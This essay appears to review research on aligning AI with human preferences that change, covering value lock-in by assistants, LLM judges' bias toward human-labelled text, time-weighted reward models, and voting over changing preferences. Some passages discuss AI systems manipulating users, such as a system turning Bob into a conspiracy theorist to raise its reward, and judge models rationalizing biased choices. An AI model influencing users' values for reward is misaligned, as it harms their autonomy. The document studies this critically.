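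The paper presents these results as a model of value lock-in, in which AI systems hold people to values they would otherwise have left behind. In the basic model, however, lock-in after a single shock is only a long delay, because the paper's stability proof implies that users eventually reach the new $E$, however large $\alpha$ is. With the other rates at their default settings, and after a quick initial adjustment, the remaining gap should halve about every 30 steps when $\alpha = 0.1$ and about every 90 steps when $\alpha = 0.5$. The simulation of the bigger shock stopped 120 steps after it. By then, more than a third of the gap would remain for the strongly influenced users and less than a tenth for the others. A delay can still do lasting harm if conditions change again before people have caught up.

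Lock-in becomes more serious if people's values shape the environment. Institutions respond to what people think, so Tomašev and colleagues also consider a version in which $E$ moves towards the population's average values at a rate $\kappa$. If outside forces alone would move $E$ at speed $v_0$, it settles at

$$v = \frac{v_0}{1 + \frac{\kappa}{w}\left(1 + \frac{\alpha}{\lambda}\right)}$$

With $v_0 = 0.01$, $\kappa = 0.1$ and the other numbers as before, society changes at half its natural speed if assistants have no influence, and at a quarter of its natural speed if they do. In the second case the user's lag is only 0.075, because the environment has also slowed down, so someone who measured only how far people were behind their institutions would see little wrong.

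### Are the newest values the best ones?

All of this assumes that $E$ is where people's values ought to be. In the model, a user's utility is highest when $V$ equals $E$ and falls as the two move apart, so an assistant that holds people back lowers their utility by definition. Tomašev and colleagues admit that this assumption may be wrong when conditions shift in a harmful direction, such as the erosion of protections for human rights. Anchoring people to their earlier values could then protect them. The equations are the same in either case, so whether a lag of 0.3 harms or benefits people depends on whether the new norm is better than the old one.

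Composing could be either kind of case. When machines write good music cheaply, a student who hasn't noticed may train for a career that no longer exists. An assistant that encouraged her based on last year's conversations would harm her. But better machines give her no reason to love composing less for its own sake. If her friends and employers begin to treat it as pointless, she will fit in more easily by agreeing with them, and $E$ moves towards their attitude because fitting in counts as utility in the model. An assistant that remembered how much she used to enjoy composing might then help her by bringing it up. The model doesn't determine whether her earlier or later preferences ought to count.

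The model also leaves out $c$. In the basic version, $E$ drifts or jumps for outside reasons, but in the composing example, AI systems themselves change the conditions people adapt to. If AI progress sets the speed $v$, doubling the pace of progress doubles both the user's lag and the assistant's.

We don't know how large any of these effects would be, because the paper does not estimate $\alpha$, $\lambda$ or $w$ from real users. It does cite evidence that AI can influence people. In one experiment, writing with an opinionated language model shifted people's views on policy. In another, short conversations with AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. But in these experiments AI moved people towards new opinions, while the model's lag arises because an assistant pulls its user back towards her old ones. Researchers could test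 for this pull directly by randomly giving some people an assistant with a long memory of them and others one that forgets, then comparing how quickly their opinions change after important news.

### Models that favour human-labelled writing

A system can also learn an exaggerated version of a human preference. Smart and colleagues observe that researchers increasingly use language models instead of people to judge other models' answers. If the judging models give something more weight than people do, a system trained on their judgments may learn the exaggeration and keep it after people have changed their minds.

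Haverals and Martin (2026), in *The Human-Authorship Halo*, found such an exaggeration in judgments of literary style. They used Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style* (1947), which retells one trivial incident on a bus in 99 styles. For 30 of the styles, they paired Barbara Wright's English translation of Queneau with a version by GPT-4. They asked 556 people and 13 language models which version in each pair better matched the style. They collected some judgments with no labels, some with correct labels, and some with reversed labels, which credited GPT-4's version to Queneau and Queneau's to GPT-4.

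The table shows how often the judges chose GPT-4's version.

| Judges | No labels | Correct labels | Reversed labels | Reversed minus correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 55.3% | 47.8% | 61.5% | 13.7 points |
| Language models | 49.4% | 29.8% | 64.1% | 34.3 points |

The people and the models both favoured whichever version was labelled as human, but the models' bias was 2.5 times as large. Each of the 13 models was more biased than the people were on average. Because both labels change at once, the bias could come from favouring work labelled as human, marking down work labelled as AI-made, or both.

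The labels named Queneau, so judges may have been deferring to a published author. Haverals and Martin tested this on the models with plainer labels, "Human-authored" and "AI-authored", and then with labels that favoured the machine by calling it an award-winning AI. The models' bias stayed about the same. The researchers did not repeat these tests with people, so part of the human bias may come from respect for Queneau, though more than two-thirds of the participants had not heard of the book. If part of it does, people care even less about human authorship itself than the table suggests, and the models exaggerate that preference even more.

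The result is not explained by GPT-4's prose either. In another study, 14 models wrote their own versions in all 30 styles and judged one another's work against Queneau's. The bias was 25.8 points across 17,596 judgments.

One of the styles was a lipogram, a text that avoids a particular letter, here "e". The translation of Queneau followed the rule, but GPT-4's version broke it nine times. Under correct labels, the models chose GPT-4's faulty version in 11 of 38 judgments. When it carried Queneau's name, they chose it in 23 of 36, and one model praised it for leaving out the letter. People chose it less often under the false label, in 6 of 33 judgments compared with 12 of 31 under the correct one. With so few judgments, that drop could be chance, but people clearly did not become as lenient as the models.

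The models also changed their standards to suit the labels. One model dismissed GPT-4's Cockney version as standard English with some slang when it was labeled correctly, but found it more natural and less forced when it was labeled as human-written. Haverals and Martin compared 5,846 pairs of explanations in which the same model judged the same two texts under correct and reversed labels. The model switched its choice in 32.5% of the pairs. When the models argued about whether a text followed the rules of its form, they switched sides about 30% of the time, but they did so only 9% of the time when they argued about clarity.

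### Did preference training cause the bias?

Haverals and Martin suggest that preference training may have contributed to models' bias against AI-made work. This training uses human judgments as the standard, which could teach models to defer to people and to say what users want to hear. The researchers also suggest that models learned the bias from ordinary text, in which mentions of AI-made work often come with criticism. Their experiments cannot separate these explanations because they included no base models, which have learned to predict text but have not yet had preference training.

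Preference training does not fully explain why models favour human work. Raters usually compare two answers that both come from language models, so the training does not directly reward this bias. It would have to produce the bias indirectly, perhaps by making models flatter people or speak modestly about AI.

Ordinary text is a simpler source of the bias, but it doesn't obviously explain why models would be more biased than the people who wrote it. People may criticize AI work in writing more than they avoid it in practice. When Abel and Johnson asked people about a story, the AI label lowered their ratings but made almost no difference to what they would pay to finish it. A model trained on text would learn from the criticism but get little evidence of what people would pay.

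The models might also be treating the label as evidence of quality. A judge that can't tell which of two passages is better might reasonably pick the one labeled as human, especially if much of what it learned about AI writing dates from when that writing was worse. Language models are bad at detecting individual letters, which might be why they relied so heavily on the label in the lipogram. If so, the bias comes from outdated information about quality rather than a preference for human authors. But then telling the models that the AI had won awards should have reduced the bias, and it did not noticeably do so.

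Researchers could test one model at each stage of its training, using the same passages and labels. Base models don't reliably follow instructions, so the test would need to compare the probabilities the model assigns to the two possible answers. If the bias were already about 34 points in the base model, ordinary text would be the likely source. If it rose from 14 to 34 after preference training, that training would explain why models are more biased than people. Researchers should also test newer models, since those in the study date from mid-2025 or earlier.

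Whatever the cause, a developer who used these models in place of human raters would overestimate how much people care about human authorship. The error could grow. If people's bias fell from 14 points to 5, the old models would still have a bias of about 34, and new models trained on their judgments might learn the same bias.

### Recording when people expressed a preference

Developers can reduce some of these errors by recording when their data was collected. *Right Now, Wrong Then* (2024) lets the scores in the usual reward-model formula change over time. During training, a discount parameter $\gamma$ makes older comparisons count for less. As $\gamma$ approaches 1, the method approaches the usual one, which weights all comparisons equally. If the discount applied monthly and $\gamma$ were 0.9, a comparison from a year ago would count for 28% as much as a new one.

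Discounting would help a system keep up with the composer's falling ratings, but it can't show why they fell. It also gives little weight to the evidence that could. Suppose her rating was 7.5 when $c$ was 0.1 and is 6.5 now that $c$ is 0.3. If $F$ has not changed, then

$$S = \frac{7.5 - 6.5}{0.3 - 0.1} = 5$$

A developer who wants to estimate $S$ should therefore keep the old ratings at full weight and record machines' ability at each date. The estimate is fragile, since an error of only 0.3 in the difference between the ratings would make it wrong by 1.5. It also depends on $F$ having stayed the same, and a change in $F$ is what the developer would most like to detect.

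Kobalczyk and van der Schaar recommend deliberately varying the features that matter while collecting data. A developer could release a composing program in some randomly chosen cities a few months before others and compare composers' ratings. Choosing the cities at random would address the problem that early adopters differ from everyone else. But news of the program would reach the other cities, and composers there might already feel that their skill was less rare.

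### Asking again, and asking why

Developers could also ask the same people the same questions later. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) show in *Moral Change or Noise?* how hard the answers would be to interpret. They asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney, and analysed the answers of 404 people who completed three to five sessions over up to two weeks. Six of the choices came up repeatedly, and on average people changed their answers to these about 6–20% of the time, more often when the choice was difficult.

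The researchers also trained models on each person's choices in one session and used the models to predict that person's later choices. For the 153 people whose answers and apparent ways of deciding were both relatively unstable, the predictions became less accurate over time in three of four tests.

Little about kidney allocation is likely to have changed in two weeks, so these figures suggest how often people change their answers even so. If the composer gives a different answer a year after AI music arrives, the difference may only reflect the same randomness. A developer who surveys thousands of people can average out much of it, but a personal assistant has only one user.

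Faster learning makes the problem worse. In the model by Tomašev and colleagues, raising the learning rate $\lambda$ from 0.05 to 0.5 cuts the assistant's distance behind a steadily changing user from 0.2 to 0.02. But if each observation of her values contains an independent random error, the typical resulting error in $M$ rises from 16% to 58% of the error in a single observation. An assistant that learns fast enough to avoid holding its user back will therefore also respond to her passing moods.

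Some of the changes that Keswani and colleagues found were systematic, with many participants relying on fewer facts about the patients as the sessions went on. They may have been getting tired, in which case a system should learn from their earlier answers, or they may have worked out what mattered to them, in which case it should learn from the later ones. Their choices don't show which explanation is right, so Keswani and colleagues recommend collecting people's reasons as well.

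A developer could learn something from a good question that they could not learn from a million ratings at $c = 0.1$. The developer could ask the composer whether she would still want to write music if a program could do it better. If she says she would lose most of her interest, $S$ is probably large. But her forecast may be wrong, and any reasons she gives afterwards may be rationalizations.

Language models can't easily supply the reasons for her. When the models studied by Haverals and Martin switched their choice after the labels changed, at least one of the standards they cited also switched sides in 96% of cases, so their explanations supported whatever they had chosen. Developers would learn more by interviewing the same people before releasing a system and a year later, but by then the system would be in use and they could not easily lower $c$ again.

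## Combining preferences that change at different speeds

A developer who interviews the same people before and after releasing a system must decide how to combine two sets of preferences. Social choice theory, the mathematical study of group decisions, gives limited help because it usually treats a voting rule as a function that takes everyone's rankings at one moment and returns a winner. *Borda Aggregation Dynamics of Preference Orderings on Networks* (2026) describes this as a "one-shot mapping" that theorists assume to be free of influence or persuasion. That assumption is harmless when a club is choosing a restaurant for the evening. But if the decision itself changes what people want, their rankings are partly a result of the choice they are supposed to guide.

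### One electorate, two ballots

Suppose 100 people must choose a policy for a skill such as composing. Under X, schools teach it to everyone. Under Y, people leave it to machines, and under Z, the government funds a small elite. The group votes once before machines master the skill and once after.

| Voters | Ranking before | Ranking after |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | X > Z > Y | X > Z > Y |
| 35 | Z > X > Y | Y > Z > X |
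| 25 | Y > X > Z | Y > X > Z |

On the first ballot, X beats Y by 75 to 25 and Z by 65 to 35. On the second, Y beats both X and Z by 60 to 40, though only 35 people have changed their minds. Those 35 may have the same values as before. If they supported an elite because they wanted excellent music and nobody else could write it, learning that machines now can would be enough to change their votes.

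If we pool the two ballots, X beats Y by 115 to 85. If the later ballot counts double, X still wins, by 155 to 145. In general, if each later vote counts $w$ times as much as an earlier one, Y beats X only when

$$25 + 60w > 75 + 40w$$

so $w$ must be greater than 2.5. With equal weights, Y also loses to Z by 115 to 85, which puts the policy that 60 people now rank first in last place.

Developers pool ballots like this whenever they train a reward model on comparisons collected over several years and ignore the dates. A reward model is even slower to change than a vote because it gives each policy a single score, which also reflects that X does better than Y against Z. If the data contain equal numbers of comparisons for every pair of policies, Y overtakes X only when the later comparisons outnumber the earlier ones by more than six to one. A developer with four years of data from before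 mechanization would need more than 24 years of later data.

Discounting old data speeds this up. With the monthly discount of 0.9 from the earlier example, a year-old ballot counts 28% as much as a new one. Y would then beat X in a direct vote by 67 to 61, but the reward model would still score X higher.

Whether the old ballots deserve any weight depends on why people's answers changed. Keswani and colleagues found that people often changed their answers about kidney patients within two weeks. They ask whether a system should follow the earlier preference, the later one, an average or neither, and they think the answer depends on whether the change was arbitrary or came from adopting new values. Averaging is useful for arbitrary changes because they tend to cancel out. In the example, though, 35 people moved in the same direction, so averaging mainly delays the result.

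A discount also reduces the weight of everyone's old votes, including those of the 65 people who never changed their minds. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) describes a family of methods that could avoid this. They represent each person's preferences as a mixture of a few shared scoring functions, so a developer needs to estimate only a few mixture weights for each new person. The developer could re-estimate these weights for the 35 people who did change their minds and leave the others alone. The paper's own system adapts to new data after values have changed, rather than predicting the change. It would work equally well if values had changed in the reverse order, which allows the researchers to test it on historical data but also means it can't show whether a society's newer preferences are better than its older ones.

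Developers may also notice a change late because people change at different speeds. If the 35 switch one at a time, X keeps its majority over Y until the 25th switch ties the vote. Annual polls that reported only the winner would show no change for most of that period.

### Choices that people approve only afterwards

In the example so far, the machines arrive whatever the group chooses. Suppose instead that the 35 change their rankings only if the group adopts Y, perhaps because they come to like machine-made music once they live with it. A year later, 60 people will prefer Y to X if the group adopted Y, and 75 will prefer X to Y if it adopted X. Most people will be glad of the decision either way. The philosophers Caspar Hare and Brian Hedden call such choices self-reinforcing.

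A company could release a capability that most people oppose, then defend the release with a later poll showing that most people welcome it. Such a poll is weak evidence that the company was right, because most people might also have been glad if the company had not released it.

Halpern and colleagues found a similar pattern in 2013 among terminally ill patients choosing between comfort care and treatment to extend their lives. When comfort care was already ticked on the form, 77% chose it, compared with 43% when life extension was ticked. The researchers then told the patients that they had assigned the forms at random, and let them choose again. Only 2 of 132 changed their choices. Some may not have wanted to reopen a painful question, but keeping their choices can't show that they had received the better form, since patients with the opposite form kept theirs too.

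Later approval can be even less informative when an AI system helped produce it. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) points out that we can't tell whether a system respects people's agency or shapes what they want just by checking that it satisfies their expressed preferences.

Other choices are self-frustrating, meaning that people come to regret whichever option they take. In Pettigrew's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2018), a woman called Cheragh is deciding whether to write a novel. Writing it would raise her literary standards so much that she would consider it a failure. If she didn't write it, she would keep her present standards and wish she had written it.

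A group could face the same problem with machine music. While only people can compose, 60 out of 100 members might want a program that writes music on request. Once everyone has it, 60 might miss the time when composing was a rare ability. If the group voted every year, it would release the program, withdraw it and release it again. In practice, nobody can withdraw a model that people have already downloaded, so the group may be unable to reverse its first decision.

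Pettigrew argues that we should not settle such choices by whether we will later be glad of them or regret them. He imagines a cafeteria with two menus, each beginning with a pill. Pill A comes with lemon sorbet and makes him love the sorbet, but love dark chocolate ice cream even more. Pill B comes with the ice cream and makes him hate both desserts, the ice cream slightly less. He will prefer the ice cream whichever menu he picks, but he should obviously pick the one with the sorbet, because then he will love what he eats.

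The same reasoning applies when a company decides whether to release a capability. Suppose that after a release, people would rate the release 7 out of 10 and holding back 4. If the company held back, they would rate holding back 9 and a release 3. Both choices are self-reinforcing because people would prefer whichever one the company made, but they would be more satisfied if it held back. A poll taken only after the release would miss this because it would record a rating of 4 for holding back, not the 9 people would give if the company had held back.

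If this comparison counted only later satisfaction, a government could do well by lowering people's standards instead of improving their lives. Pettigrew considers a choice between reducing oppression and coming to accept it. He responds to the problem by also giving some weight to a person's present values.

### A person as a group of selves

Pettigrew treats a person as a group made up of past, present and future selves, with the present self making decisions on the group's behalf. Each option gets a weighted sum of the selves' ratings:

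$$V(a) = \sum_i \alpha_i U_i(a)$$

Here $U_i(a)$ is how highly the person's self at time $i$ would rate life under option $a$ if she chose it, and the weights $\alpha_i$ add up to 1. When the outcome is uncertain, she averages over the possibilities using her current beliefs.

Pettigrew gives the example of Aneri, who is choosing between jobs as a police officer and a conservation officer. She would rate conservation work 6 at every time. Her past and present selves rate police work only 2 because it leaves little room for self-direction, but if she joined the police she would come to value conformity and rate it 18. If $\alpha$ is the weight she gives to her future self, police work comes out ahead when

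$$2(1 - \alpha) + 18\alpha > 6$$

which means that $\alpha$ must be above one quarter. A composition student deciding whether to give up writing music and select machine-made pieces for films could reason in the same way, if she could predict how much she would come to like the job.

Pettigrew suggests giving a self more weight if it shares more of the present self's memories, beliefs and values. A future self therefore counts for less as its values move further from the present ones, which stops an extreme future self from dominating the weighted sum just because it feels strongly. A past self can also earn weight by having made sacrifices that benefit the person now.

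In her *Review of Richard Pettigrew’s Choosing for Changing Selves* (2022), the philosopher Susanne Burri objects that Pettigrew's theory gives little practical guidance, because rationality alone doesn't determine the weights given to different selves. Pettigrew thinks that Fernando, who now wants to give part of his pension to charity but expects to become less generous, should commit himself to the donation. Burri imagines Fernanda, who is selfish now and expects to become generous. If closeness to present values decides the weights, Fernanda should commit herself to spending the money on quirky portraits. Burri thinks it would be at least as reasonable to give more weight to the morally better self. The theory allows either weighting, so it can support either decision.

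Groups face the same difficulty. Pettigrew's method needs ratings on a common scale, and ballots supply only rankings, but we can weight votes similarly. Suppose votes cast at the time of a decision count three times as much as the same people's votes at the other date. Before mechanization, X beats Y by 265 to 135 if the group can foresee the later ballot (3 × 75 + 40 against 3 × 25 + 60). Afterwards, Y wins by 205 to 195. The weighting rule is the same both times, but the winner changes because the triple weight moves from the earlier ballot to the later one.

 

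### Voting rules that plan ahead

Parkes and Procaccia (2013), in *Dynamic Social Choice with Evolving Preferences*, build the effect of decisions on voters into the voting rule. Their example is MoveOn, an American advocacy group whose members' priorities shift each time it campaigns for a cause. In their model, a state is a complete list of everyone's current rankings. Each decision leads to new rankings with certain probabilities and earns a reward, and the organizers look for the rule that maximizes

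$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t)$$

where $s_t$ is the state at time $t$, $a_t$ is the decision, and the discount $\gamma$ makes later rewards count for less.

With 100 voters and three policies, there are about $10^{78}$ possible states. But if all the voters respond to decisions in the same way, the organizers only need to know how many people hold each ranking, which leaves about 97 million states. Parkes and Procaccia use this shortcut to find the best rule in a reasonable time.

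Someone still has to choose the reward. It could be 1 whenever the group adopts a policy that beats every rival by majority vote, or 1 whenever it adopts the organizers' favourite. Suppose the organizers favour Y, and adopting Y would win over the 35. They could impose Y against the wishes of 75 people and have majority support a year later.

To prevent this kind of abuse, Parkes and Procaccia add conditions from ordinary voting theory. One forbids any policy that everyone ranks below some other policy. This would not stop the organizers, because 25 people already rank Y first. Another requires the organizers to adopt any policy that beats all its rivals, so they would have to adopt X. But this condition applies only to current preferences. If a company releases the program without asking anyone and the 35 change their minds, the group would then have to adopt Y.

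*Social Choice with Changing Preferences* (Kulkarni and Neth, 2020) shows that conditions that seem harmless in a single vote can also do harm over time. Suppose everyone would rate a month of listening to machine music 6 and a month of music lessons 5, but lessons would raise their rating of the next month's playing to 9. Following their unanimous preference each month gives a total of 12 over two months, while starting with lessons gives 14. Comparing these totals makes sense only if a 9 from someone who has learned to play is comparable with a 6 from someone who hasn't.

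The model also assumes that we know how people will respond to each decision. To learn this for skills that machines have mastered, researchers would need the kind of repeated surveys that hardly anyone has run. The model's list of options is fixed, but mechanization adds the option of leaving a skill, such as composing, to machines. Parkes and Procaccia suggest grouping options under broad headings that last for decades, but a heading such as "music policy" would hide the choice of whether to leave composing to machines.

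### A measuring rod that changes length

Economists usually judge a policy by how well it satisfies people's preferences. Von Weizsäcker (2005), in *The Welfare Economics of Adaptive Preferences*, asks how this can work if the policy changes those preferences, since the standard for judging the policy then changes too. Samuel Bowles and Herbert Gintis had raised a related problem in 1993, asking why we should satisfy the wants people happen to have if different starting conditions would have given them different ones.

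Von Weizsäcker's answer depends on how preferences change. He calls them adaptive if people value their actual situation more highly than they would if they lived in a different one. For example, people may prefer whichever they are used to, human concerts or machine music. He proves that, under some further assumptions, a series of steps that are each an improvement by the person's preferences at the time can never lead back to the start. Economists can then speak of progress even as tastes change, because people who resist change take only steps good enough to overcome their resistance.

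People with anti-adaptive preferences start to miss whatever they have given up. They can then feel better off after every change and still end up back where they started, like the voters who kept releasing and withdrawing the music program.

Machine mastery could make preferences adaptive if listeners grow used to machine music and stop missing human composers. It could also make them anti-adaptive if listeners value human work more as it becomes rarer, in which case the theorem does not apply. We can't yet tell from the label experiments which is happening, because none of them shows whether the premium on human work has grown or shrunk.

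In a later draft, *Freedom, Wealth and Adaptive Preferences* (2013), von Weizsäcker argues that adaptive preferences make majority voting too conservative. As a plausible example, though without polling data, he suggests that the British, Germans and Swiss each strongly prefer their own way of financing health care, so none would vote for another country's system even if it were better. He therefore welcomes "preference entrepreneurs" such as Steve Jobs, who launch products that most people would have rejected beforehand but buy eagerly afterwards.

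The argument is more convincing for products that people can refuse. Someone who dislikes a new phone can choose not to buy it, but a composer can't opt out of a world where machines compose. Eager buyers are evidence that the program pleases its customers, but not that it has made composers better off or that customers gain more than composers lose.

### Should practitioners count for more than audiences?

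Suppose a music program benefits each of 990 listeners by 0.3 points and harms each of 10 composers by 40 points. The listeners would win a vote by 990 to 10, although the composers' total loss of 400 points outweighs the listeners' total gain of 297. An equal vote doesn't account for how much each person has at stake. Composers also know things about composing that listeners don't, including what people would lose if nobody learned it.

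But large stakes don't always justify a veto. If each listener gained 0.5 points instead, the gains would total 495 and outweigh the same losses. Practitioners also have an interest in keeping their skill scarce, as Joshua Gans suggested when he described mathematicians' protests as a loss of control by incumbents. And some practitioners benefit from the machines. Top Go players lost prestige because of Go programs, but some women got better training from them. Weighting votes by stakes would also give everyone a reason to exaggerate their losses.

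The best argument for practitioners is that their losses should count in full, which doesn't require giving them extra votes. Listeners could keep the program and use some of their gains to compensate composers. That would work for lost income, but money may not replace what Lee Sedol lost when he stopped seeing Go as an art.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) proposes that the affected groups negotiate standards for each kind of AI system instead of having their preferences added up. Composers and listeners who disagree about whether machine music is a good thing might still agree that a program should label its output and not imitate living composers without permission. Such an agreement could survive changes in taste better than a vote, since it doesn't depend on everyone wanting the same outcome. But composers would bargain from a weak position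 if a company could release the program during the negotiations.

The timing of a vote or survey can favour one side, regardless of who is allowed to take part. Listeners may get used to machine music within months, while a composer who has spent thirty years learning the craft may take much longer or never adjust. A vote soon after the technology is released would then combine listeners' new preferences with composers' old ones. Waiting does not solve the problem, because the composers who mind most may leave the profession. A survey of active Go professionals in 2020 would have missed Lee, who had retired the year before, and a survey of Go teachers today would include Nate Morse, who took up the game only after AlphaGo's victory. Changes in who is surveyed could therefore make practitioners appear to have accepted the machines even if none of them had changed their mind.

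## Whether human preferences can serve as a fixed target

The date of a survey can decide its result, so a developer might prefer to find out once, very carefully, what people want and build AI systems to serve that. The argument against this plan is short:

1. Alignment aims at what people value.
2. Capable AI changes what people value.
3. Some of this change is more than the correction of mistakes.
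4. So no set of preferences from a single date is the target of alignment.

The conclusion also depends on an unstated assumption that the preferences people hold at one date have no more authority than those they hold at another, which is sometimes false. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, by Micah Carroll and colleagues, gives the example of Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to ignore that request and order fast food. The assistant has some reason to obey her earlier request, because she made it to bind herself. But hardly anyone who rates a piece of music means to bind their future self, let alone the next generation, so the assumption is reasonable for most preferences that developers collect.

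### Testing the premises

Some AI systems depend more than others on knowing what people value. A translation program has to translate well, and the standard for a good translation could stay the same even if people lost all interest in translating for themselves. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that people who rate chatbots' answers usually judge whether an answer meets a standard, such as being helpful or harmless, rather than saying what they want for themselves. The premise that alignment aims at what people value fits an assistant that advises someone for years much better than it fits a translation program.

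People's choices are an unreliable guide to their values. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) gives three reasons not to align AI with the preferences people reveal through their behaviour: people sometimes want things that harm them, they sometimes want to control or hurt others, and they adapt their wants to their circumstances. Choices also provide reliable information only about the options people face. Someone who paid for composition lessons in 2010 never had to choose between those lessons and a program that composed better than her teacher.

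AI clearly changes people's judgments, at least briefly. In Santoro and Monin's experiments, reading one article changed how essential people considered some traits to being human. We don't know whether AI changes people's values for years, since nobody has followed the same people for that long. But a fixed record of preferences would go out of date even without AI. *Constructive Alignment*, by Max Kanwal and Caryn Tran, reviews surveys in which values differ between generations and are linked to economic security. AI makes the problem more urgent if it speeds up the change, and more awkward because developers trying to serve people's values are also changing them.

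The most important claim, that some of the change in values is more than error correction, also has the weakest support. Changed beliefs could explain both Hofstadter's lower opinion of chess and the proposed hiring rules in theoretical computer science. People who rate love as more essential after reading about AI may only be remembering what they already cared about. If every change in values were like this, old preferences would still be a bad target because they contain old mistakes. But what people would have wanted had they known the facts would be a fixed target.

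No evidence from chess, Go, art or mathematics rules out the possibility that mechanization only teaches people facts and leaves their values unchanged, but other research makes it unlikely. Kanwal and Tran cite studies in which people's priorities shift as they age, and others in which choosing an option makes people like it more. The effect of choosing is most common when people were unsure what they wanted, so part of it may be people learning what they like. Still, many other changes in people's lives affect what they care about, so it would be surprising if mechanization never did.

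### Old values, new objects

The case for a fixed target is stronger if it accepts that preferences change. Perhaps everyone keeps wanting connection, understanding and status, and only looks for them in different places. Kanwal and Tran divide preferences into four layers: short-term wants, goals that are means to other goals, commitments tied to a person's identity, and abstract values such as security, achievement and benevolence. They cite research in which people keep a goal but change how they pursue it, and research in which people from many cultures organize their values around the same few dimensions.

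Suppose that the worth of an activity $x$ to a person is

$$W(x) = \sum_k w_k\, m_k(x)$$

where $w_k$ is how much she cares about final value $k$ and $m_k(x)$ is how well the activity serves it. Say that her weights are 0.5 for connection, 0.2 for understanding and 0.3 for status. Before machines compose, composing serves these values at 8, 7 and 9 out of 10, so it is worth 8.1 to her. Afterwards it serves them at 6, 7 and 3, and its worth falls to 5.3. Her weights haven't changed. An AI system could treat them as a fixed target and keep updating its estimates of what serves them.

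This could explain much of the revaluation in chess, Go and mathematics, but people in many cultures may recognize the same values and still weight them differently. Tomašev and colleagues cite work by the political scientist Ronald Inglehart in which people who grow up with scarcity put more weight on conformity and security, while stability leads people to emphasize autonomy and self-expression. If AI makes a society richer or less secure, it could change how people weight their values as well as what serves those values.

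The reply also assumes that people don't love particular things for their own sake. A father who values his daughter would not exchange her for a more affectionate child, even if connection were the only value on his list. If a composer loves composing in the same way, then composing is one of her final values, and the list becomes longer and less stable. A system that used only her weights might steer her to any hobby worth 5.4, even if that hobby couldn't replace composing for her.

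The reply is also too easy to protect from evidence, because almost any change in what people want can be described as the same value with a new object if the value is defined broadly enough. To test the reply, researchers would have to measure how much people care about each value before a machine masters a skill, and predict what they will do next. The reply would gain support if the people who cared most about status moved to other competitive skills while those who cared about understanding kept composing.

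### A country that stops prizing composition

Suppose people in one country rate the worth of having human composers at 8 out of 10. Fifteen years after machines learn to compose, they rate it at 3, music schools are closing, and few children learn to write music. The earlier population would have said 6 if they had fully understood machine music and its effects. Two points of the fall therefore come from information and three from a change in values. If a ministry uses an AI system to decide how many music schools to fund, somebody has to tell the system which of the three ratings to use.

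If the system keeps the earlier preferences, it will fund schools as if composing were still worth 8. This protects composing from a passing fashion, which matters a lot if nobody can revive a tradition once it dies out. But two of those eight points rest on mistakes, and the system would impose an earlier generation's tastes on children who never shared them. That would be deliberate value lock-in, whereas in Tomašev's simulations people's values lagged as a side effect of out-of-date assistants.

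If it follows current preferences, it will act on the rating of 3. Living people get the schools they want, and the policy can change again when their preferences change. The danger is that anyone who can change the public's taste can change the target. A company that sells machine music could persuade people that human composers don't matter, and the ministry would then close the schools that train the company's competitors. Pettigrew would give some weight to the preferences at both dates, but his theory doesn't settle how much.

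A third option is to idealize preferences by asking what people would want under better conditions. The best-known version in AI is coherent extrapolated volition, which the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed in 2004. In his proposal, an AI system should, roughly, act on the wishes people would share if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had grown up further together.

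Better information would move the earlier population from 8 to 6 but leave the later population at 3, assuming the later population already knows what machine music is like. By definition, information can't remove the remaining gap of three points. Yudkowsky's other conditions might, since people who reflected together for long enough might all settle on, say, 5. If they didn't, the extrapolated wishes would not cohere and the ministry would have no answer.

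Anyone who tried to work out these wishes would also have to make choices much like the ministry's original one, such as whether the imagined population grows up with machine music and in what order it learns the facts. Kanwal and Tran recall an experiment by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky in which people liked a medical treatment better when told the chance of survival than when told the equivalent chance of death. If wording matters that much, two equally truthful briefings could produce different ideal preferences. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues add that it is far from clear how to put such an abstract principle into practice.

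### Eight objectives and their flaws

Carroll and colleagues put the choice between these answers into mathematical form. Their symbol for a person's changeable standards, $\theta$, covers beliefs and emotions as well as preferences. If a system takes action $a_t$ in state of the world $s_t$ at time $t$, its total reward is

$$U = \sum_t R_\theta(s_t, a_t)$$

and the designer has to decide which $\theta$ to use. With $\theta_t$, the person's standards at each moment judge that moment. With $\theta_0$, the standards they started with judge everything.

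In the paper's main example, a system can turn a man called Bob into a conspiracy theorist by showing him conspiracy content. Bob rates this at −100 at first and at +100 once he believes the theories. If the system adds up his ratings as he gives them, the total is −100 after the first step, zero after the second and positive from the third, so it converts him. Bob's original standards would never allow this, although his new ones would always require it.

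These numbers don't show that converting Bob is wrong. If the system had instead taught him to enjoy difficult music that he used to find painful, the numbers could be the same and many people would approve. Carroll and colleagues also point out that a different story with identical mathematics can make the influence seem desirable.

They compare eight objectives, and each has a serious flaw:

| Objective | Whose standards count | Main flaw |
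|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each moment | Rewards making people easier to please |
| Final reward | The person's at the end | Rewards changing people so that they approve of whatever happened |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | Locks in early standards, and may still reward influence |
| Natural shifts | Those the person would have had without the system | Gives up on helping people improve on those standards, and may still reward influence |
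| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each moment, but the system may not alter how they develop | Often allows only inaction |
| Myopic reward | The person's now, ignoring all later effects | Rewards influence that pays immediately, and limits what the system can do |
| Privileged reward | One set the designer considers correct | The designer must choose it, and it may still reward influence |
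| ParetoUD | Every set the person could come to have | Often allows only inaction |

Keeping a country's earlier preferences corresponds to initial reward, following current ones to real-time reward, and coherent extrapolated volition to privileged reward. Serving someone's initial standards can still reward changing those standards. Carroll and colleagues explain this with an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy, but he will hate it if he becomes one. A system that serves his original ambition will push him into poetry and keep him there, however miserable he is. Likewise, a ministry that served the old rating of 8 might fill its music schools with pupils who came to hate composing.

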